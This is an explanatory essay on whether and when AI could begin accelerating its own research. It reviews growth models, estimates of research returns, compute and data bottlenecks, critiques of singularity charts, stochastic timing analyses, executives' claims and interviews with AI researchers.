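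The first condition is implicit in the standard equation, which treats progress as continuous, so each improvement speeds up research as soon as it is found. But somebody has to train the new model or build the new chip first. If this delay has a minimum above zero, an r above 1 can produce growth faster than any exponential, but not a finite-time singularity. Ord therefore considers finite growth of this kind the default outcome of a strong loop.

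Shrinking doubling times can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose every turn takes six months, and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. Someone who assumed that each doubling would take half as long as the last would predict infinite capability after a year. But after two years, capability would be about 33,000 times its starting level. Ord gives a milder example, in which monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. Growth that kept rising this way would be faster than exponential but always finite.

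### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the turns of any useful loop to zero. One plausible path has four phases. At first, people do most of the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. Then AI takes on more of the work and the turns get shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential. When the turns can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, the room for improvement runs out and the curve flattens. The crossover would probably come in the second phase.

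This path assumes that each turn improves capability by a constant percentage. If each turn added a constant amount instead, the third phase would be a straight line.

Nobody knows how high the curve would rise before it flattened. The limit might come from physics, the kind of chip or algorithm in use, missing training data, or a weakness in the AI that started the process. In the standard model, r must fall as software approaches its limit, and it reaches zero there because more effort brings no further progress.

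Eth and Davidson argue that the limit is probably far above the first AI that can automate its own research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs were approaching 10^26 in early 2025. If software could learn as efficiently as a brain, developers could cut the computing power for such a run by a factor of up to about 100. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. That range is an input to the paper's model, and its width gives a fair idea of the uncertainty.

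### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, measured mostly by counting published papers. If effort doubles while efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, is the only one entirely above 1, while the other two extend down to 0.7 and 0.4.

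Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. A count of language papers, for instance, misses the computer vision research that contributed a lot to residual connections, a technique used in language models. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. They estimated that software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, the combined input grew at about 1.15 a year, which puts r at about 0.96.

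Estimates for other kinds of software vary even more. Eth and Davidson list central values from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They also cite estimates of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Chip progress did not explode despite these high returns, because people did the research and the number of researchers did not double whenever chips got twice as good. An r above 1 causes acceleration only once the technology can do the research itself.

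*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the Ho and Whitfill estimates to work out how fast progress might accelerate. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson were among those who wrote the paper, which came out in September. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, as doublings recently have, nine doublings take 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

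This result requires AI to do all the research, r to stay constant and nothing else to hold progress back. It also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is surprisingly high because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17, which doesn't change the conclusion much. The uncertainty about r matters far more, because the pace would fall if r were 0.7.

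But the calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump in pace from having many more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, OpenAI's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if that AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. If the jump shortened the first doubling to one month, progress would reach ten times today's pace after three doublings, or a little over two months.

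### Computers for experiments

The standard equation leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments, which don't multiply when software improves. Ho and Whitfill tried a simple correction, based on their estimate that about two thirds of research spending at leading companies goes on computers. If that share reflects how much computers matter and their number is fixed, extra labour has only a third of its full effect, so r must be divided by three. All of their estimates of r then fall below 1.

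Whether this correction is right depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives a separate condition for each case. The table states these conditions in terms of r and β, and its middle row uses the two-thirds weight.

| How well labour replaces computing power | Condition for an explosion | Result if r is 1.9 |
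|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | r is above 1 | Explosion |
| Partly (σ equal to 1) | r ÷ 3 is above 1 | Fades |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is below 0 | Fades |

In the bottom row, the available computers limit research effort, even with unlimited labour. Progress could then explode only if β were negative, meaning that each improvement made the next one easier to find. But a fixed number of people could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

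To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and computers at various times from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, so a company that could easily substitute it for staff should have bought far more of it per employee. In the baseline model, σ was 2.58, which belongs in the top row. When they counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it belongs in the bottom row.

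The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

A better answer needs evidence on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. If developers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run an experiment of that size. But the largest models would grow too, and a result from a tiny model might not hold for them. Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*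 that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and confirm. This supports the bottom row, although researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones.

In a blog post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that with σ slightly below 1, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Davidson later accepted a commenter's objection to the simplest version of this model. The ratio of labour to computing power has changed enormously, yet neither has become the hard limit that the model predicts. The objection is weaker if the scarce resource is experiments near the size of the largest models. A 30-fold ceiling would rule out a singularity, but it is far above the twofold speed-up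 that the removal test requires.

### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

AI models may also run short of training data. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Reinforcement learning can make up for this in mathematics, programming and probably much of AI research, where a computer can quickly check a model's attempts. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

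Benthall made a more general version of this argument against Bostrom. Much of intelligence consists of making good predictions, and a system can't improve its predictions indefinitely by rewriting itself. Rewriting can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. To improve its predictions further, it needs better data, which it has to collect from the world.

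Benthall also showed what happens to Bostrom's equation if a machine gets harder to improve as it gets more intelligent. In the earlier example, people contributed 20 units of effort and the machine contributed effort equal to half its intelligence, so the crossover came at an intelligence of 40. Suppose that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, is 4 plus 5% of the machine's intelligence.

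| Intelligence | Machine's share of the effort | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 400 | 91% | 9.2 |
| 4,000 | 99% | 9.9 |

The crossover happens on schedule, and the machine takes over nearly all the work. But its progress never exceeds 10 points a year, and the curve settles into a straight line.

Benthall did not consider this argument decisive, and it isn't. In the standard equation, recalcitrance that rises in proportion to ability corresponds to an r of 0.5, if we treat intelligence and efficiency as the same thing. That is well below the main estimates for AI software, but close to those estimates after the correction for computers. The limits on self-improvement exist but may be far away. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

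Tasks that AI can't do might limit progress too, as in Tadepalli's model. Even on tasks that AI does well, improvement can reach a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, research can at most double its use of the chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the system until the other parts limit progress.

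Training time is the most direct obstacle to shorter turns, because a large training run can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency doubles about every two weeks. If researchers had to wait three months for each new model, each would have to be roughly 100 times as efficient as the last to keep that pace. In the standard equation, researchers benefit from each doubling immediately, so a three-month wait would slow the acceleration.

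Developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by shortening training with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining when AI alone can keep progress speeding up, without growth in staff, computing power or any other outside input. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but that speedup doesn't meet the definition because the company's computing power was growing throughout.

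The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the last number at 6.5 because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

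For comparison, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and spread it over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That comes to about 9% per point, so acceleration was not yet sustaining itself. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones.

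The result also depends on r. With r at 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, so the 9% would already exceed it. But if uplift was only 1.55, as Greenblatt guessed, each point was worth less than 3%, which is too little at any of their central estimates. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows companies what to measure, which is how much more research they get done with each new model than with the last.

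Sales of each model also help pay for the computers that train the next, which creates another loop. In 2026 Davidson and three other economists worked out a condition for progress to accelerate by itself when many such loops run at once. Cunningham and colleagues use this condition in their own model. It uses a table of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other, and is met when the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly all the loops together amplify growth, is above 1.

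Two loops can pass this test together even if neither would alone. In an invented example, a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8% and the rate of hardware progress by 0.5%. A 1% improvement in hardware raises those rates by 0.5% and 0.6%. Each technology speeds up its own progress by less than 1%, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But when both improve by 1%, software progress speeds up by 1.3% and hardware progress by 1.1%, so both accelerate. The matrix of these four effects has a dominant eigenvalue of about 1.2.

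According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's group found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This might get around the limits on software alone, but more slowly, because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres.

### A steady tenfold speed-up

Progress can become dangerously fast even if none of these conditions holds. Ord imagines AI making research ten times as fast as it would be with people alone, and then no faster. A technology that people alone would improve by 5% a year would then improve by about 63% a year. This growth would still be exponential, with no explosion and no date at which it becomes infinite. But each year would bring as much progress as people alone would make in a decade, and governments, safety researchers and everyone else would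 have one year to adapt to it instead of ten.

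## Whether the crossing can be located on a curve

Futurists have long tried to predict the date of the singularity from charts. The best-known examples are the "Countdown to Singularity" charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Kurzweil listed major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, and plotted each by how long ago it happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of time. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gap between events shrinking from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

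Kurzweil had chosen those events himself, so he repeated the exercise with fifteen other lists, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points were more scattered but followed the same trend. He also printed a version by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had merged overlapping events into 28 "canonical milestones".

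### Whose milestones

Modis had collected the lists for his own research, and he later severely criticized Kurzweil's use of them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he wrote that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One had no dates until he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

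A larger problem is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone once told Modis that his list of milestones should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. If people forget minor events over time, a list of milestones will always look crowded near the date it was compiled, even if change has been steady. Modis thought this alone could explain the whole pattern.

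He also compared two forecasts based on the milestones. One continued the exponential trend, and the other used an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. Both fitted the past milestones well, the S-curve slightly better, but they gave very different dates for future ones. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Each gap was a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many more milestones would have followed within about two years. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

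Twenty years after his original forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that three of the exponential's milestones were due and none had appeared. This is only weak evidence against the exponential, because Modis himself decided what qualified as a milestone. He also judged too early if people need time to tell which events mattered.

### A curve with no special point

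Kurzweil's first chart stops about thirty years before his book came out. In September 2005 Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum asked why the singularity was forty years away instead of imminent.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

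Charts with ordinary axes have a similar problem. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and we scale the chart so that the latest value reaches the top. The last year's growth fills the upper half of the chart whether it ends in 1990 or 2026, so the curve always seems to shoot up at the right-hand edge. If we extend the chart by ten years, the old curve takes up only about a thousandth of the height, and the part that looked steep now looks flat. Exponential growth is also common. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of an economy that grows by 3% a year and so doubles about every 23 years.

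In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". On the countdown chart, the gap between an event and the next one is roughly half the time from that event to the present, both for the origin of life and for the personal computer. If that rule always held, another event would come halfway between the last one and the present, and infinitely many would fit in before the present. But "the present" is just the date from which the chart's maker counts. Kurzweil wrote that extending a trend requires an ordinary time axis. He was right, but this means his countdown charts are evidence only that change has sped up in the past, and can't be used to find a date.

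Kurzweil also said that by the singularity he meant the stage at which smooth growth becomes large enough to transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the same three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far greater consequences. On a logarithmic chart the two periods look identical. The later one stands out only when compared with something that isn't on the chart, such as the number of people who might use a network.

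When Kelly republished his essay in 2026, one reader argued that a system can change abruptly even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as water does when it boils. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed and admitted that he had confused this kind of transition with an intelligence explosion.

### Two curves and one chart

A crossover also depends on comparing two rates, so Kelly's objection doesn't apply to it. If the human rate of improvement grows by 5% a year and AI's rate starts lower but doubles every year, the two meet on one date, whatever scale we use to measure the technology.

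The crossing is hard to locate on a chart of actual progress because the chart has only one curve. In the invented example below, two companies improve their products at the same rate each year, but their people would have progressed at different rates without AI.

| Year | Actual rate, both companies | Company A, people alone | Company A, multiplier | Company B, people alone | Company B, multiplier |
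|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 1.3 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 24 | 15 | 1.6 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 28 | 14 | 2.0 | 24 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 13 | 2.5 | 27 | 1.2 |

At company A, people are running out of easy ideas and AI is making up for it, so AI passes the removal test just after year three. At company B, people keep finding better methods, and AI is still far from the crossover. Nobody could use the products' scores to tell the two companies apart, however many years of data they had.

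A company whose researchers are using AI cannot observe the human-only curve, so someone has to estimate it. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic is one such estimate, and most of the evidence for it is redacted.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Estimating the human-only curve usually means extending an old trend, and an old trend can fail even when it has fitted the data for a very long time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a curve fitted to two thousand years of world population. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), it was a hyperbola:

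population = constant ÷ (end date − today's date)

As the end date approaches, the denominator shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. The fitted end date was Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people were alive on it.

On this curve, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The table starts from the 1960 population of about 3 billion and compares the curve with rounded figures for the actual population.

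| Date | Hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 1993 | 6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| 2018 | 24 billion | 7.7 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion |

The forecast was still within about 10% after 33 years, halfway to the supposed singularity. An observer in 1993 could reasonably have called it a success.

It failed because the cause of the growth changed. In Kremer's explanation, more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. This loop works only as long as prosperity leads to larger populations. Modis argues that population growth slowed mainly because rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. He thinks government policy mattered less, because only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, had imposed birth control nationwide.

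Data from before that change could not have revealed when it would happen. Choosing an S-curve instead of a hyperbola doesn't solve the problem, because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population between 1900 and 2009, it levelled off at under 10 billion. When he fitted one to the years 0 to 2000, its ceiling was 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700. He warned that the second figure was very uncertain, but the same method applied to the same population gave ceilings that differ by a factor of more than 175.

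The feedback loop in AI research could weaken too, for instance if computers or data ran short. The trend that METR used as its baseline for Anthropic covered nineteen months, compared with von Foerster's two thousand years. When a fitted curve reaches infinity on some date, we can conclude at most that the equation will stop working before then. Chan, Winter and colleagues likewise treat the infinity in their own model as the point where the model breaks down.

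### When breakthroughs arrive at random

Even if the equation were right, the date could be hard to predict. The standard model treats progress as smooth, but real discoveries come one at a time and at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues worked out what happens when discoveries in such a model are random.

In their version, each improvement multiplies the software's capability by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, but gets shorter on average as capability rises. They took the strength of this feedback from Chan, Winter and colleagues, and set the starting pace at roughly one doubling every four and a half months. Without randomness, capability would become infinite after 16.65 months. Randomness can change that date a great deal, but an explosion is still certain if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, and impossible otherwise.

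| Gain from each improvement | Average time to infinity | 90% range | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out if progress consists of many small steps, but the first wait or two can decide the outcome if it depends on a few big breakthroughs. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, and Li and colleagues stress that the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

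As the date gets closer, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms but not in relative terms. With doubling-sized improvements, the 90% range for the time left is always about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. That is 10 to 32 months when doublings take four and a half months, and 2 to 7 months when they take one month. In both cases, the upper end of the range is more than three times the lower end.

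If a safety measure takes a year to put in place, work on it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. The model's expected doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so by that standard it would already be too late.

Uncertainty about r makes the range much wider. Li and colleagues gave r a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, based on one published estimate. There is then a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite because values of r only slightly above 1 produce enormously long waits.

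All these dates also depend on the assumption that researchers benefit from each improvement immediately. If there is any fixed delay, capability in the model never becomes infinite, which is consistent with Ord's condition.

### How much data it takes to notice

Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They assumed an idealized observer who knows the starting pace, sees each improvement as soon as it arrives, and knows exactly how much each one would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The observer only has to decide which of the two processes is under way, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

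| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time taken | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

Small steps require more observations but arrive much more often, so the observer can decide while most of the time remains. If each step were a doubling, software would be 512 times as capable before the observer could be confident that anything unusual was happening.

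The number of improvements needed follows what the paper calls a cube-root law. For small steps, it is approximately:

improvements needed = 3.2 ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, so 0.01 means about 1%. At that value, the tenth wait between improvements is on average about 10% shorter than the first, and the twentieth is nearly 20% shorter. Later waits are much more informative than early ones because the evidence from a single wait grows with the square of how much shorter it is. Adding up these squares makes the total evidence grow with the cube of the number of waits, so twice as many improvements give about eight times as much evidence.

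If each improvement speeds up the next by only an eighth as much, each wait between improvements provides a sixty-fourth of the evidence. The observer then needs four times as many improvements to detect the acceleration, because the total evidence grows with the cube of their number and four cubed is 64. The number of improvements needed therefore grows more slowly than the feedback weakens.

Real observers are in a much worse position because they don't know the starting pace and can't count ideas directly. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that not knowing the starting pace raises the number of improvements needed by a factor of about 1.6. Counting ideas is also hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, sorted them into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three the next day. It is unclear how many improvements that represents. Outsiders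 who see only a few new models a year have an even coarser record, and no statistical test on a coarse record can outperform the best test on the full one.

Even a successful test wouldn't show whether AI or people were responsible for the acceleration.

### People who say it has begun

Several heads of AI companies have said the singularity is here or close. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their statements in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who had been making the same claim since January, wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

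Musk seems to be talking about the level of AI's abilities. That is closest to Vinge's sense of "singularity", though Vinge meant intelligence greater than a human's in general. A machine can be superhuman at many things, such as chess, without designing anything. Musk's remark isn't relevant to any of the three tests.

Altman's remark contains no criterion. He describes a period that people can be inside, which resembles Vinge's soft takeoff, whose start observers might disagree about. OpenAI's own figures for its agents' hours would support him if he meant the labour count, but not if he meant the side-by-side test, because people were still doing nearly all the high-level planning.

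Hassabis's metaphor, which places the summit ahead, fits Kurzweil's picture of a slope that keeps getting steeper. The metaphor would be a fair description even if AI failed every test for the crossover.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which doesn't single out any special point. But according to Axios, Anthropic says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. That claim is about who does the designing, and all three tests could check it.

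Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Any progress multiplier above 1 would meet that definition, so by this standard the singularity may have begun years ago. Axios acknowledges that people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computers. AI could be the faster designer even if people chose the goals, but people who check results are still doing part of the research.

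The article also cites recent moves by senior people as evidence. Jeff Dean, for instance, was leaving his post as Google's chief scientist to start a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Such decisions are good evidence of what these people believe. They know more than outsiders do, but they are also raising money based on those beliefs.

### What researchers would look for

AI researchers who speak anonymously have less reason to promote a company. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

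The sample doesn't show what most researchers think. The interviewers invited 182 people, mainly because they had published on the subject, taken part in related workshops or been recommended, and only 14% agreed to talk. One researcher devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into some of them. The interviews are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree.

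Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects.

Participants disagreed about whether the last step would follow from the others. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many of both.

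Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. One participant said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics said the companies had investors to impress, and participants at the companies acknowledged that strong believers were more likely to leave academia and join them. The interviews suggest that where people work affects which evidence they see and what they can comfortably say about it, but they can't show which side is right.

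When Field and colleagues asked what would indicate a rapid acceleration, eight participants mentioned programming ability. One wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Another was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, which would take about five more doublings. That participant assumed one doubling every four months, which would put the milestone in the spring of 2027. Both milestones measure ability, and AI could reach them without designing anything faster than people do.

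Only three participants proposed measuring how much AI raises researchers' productivity, which was the closest any participant came to proposing the removal test. One of the three suggested looking for a tenfold gain and said the most useful step would be to measure the gain directly at the leading companies.

Outsiders may find the crossing difficult to locate. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders would see neither the actual curve nor the human-only one.

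RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that AI companies track how much of their own research AI has automated, because outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink any plans based on slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. This is a version of the labour count, and Anthropic's figure for research that AI leads, 26% in August, was about halfway to that threshold. They expect companies to hesitate, since if only one company published such figures, it might help its competitors or attract regulators.
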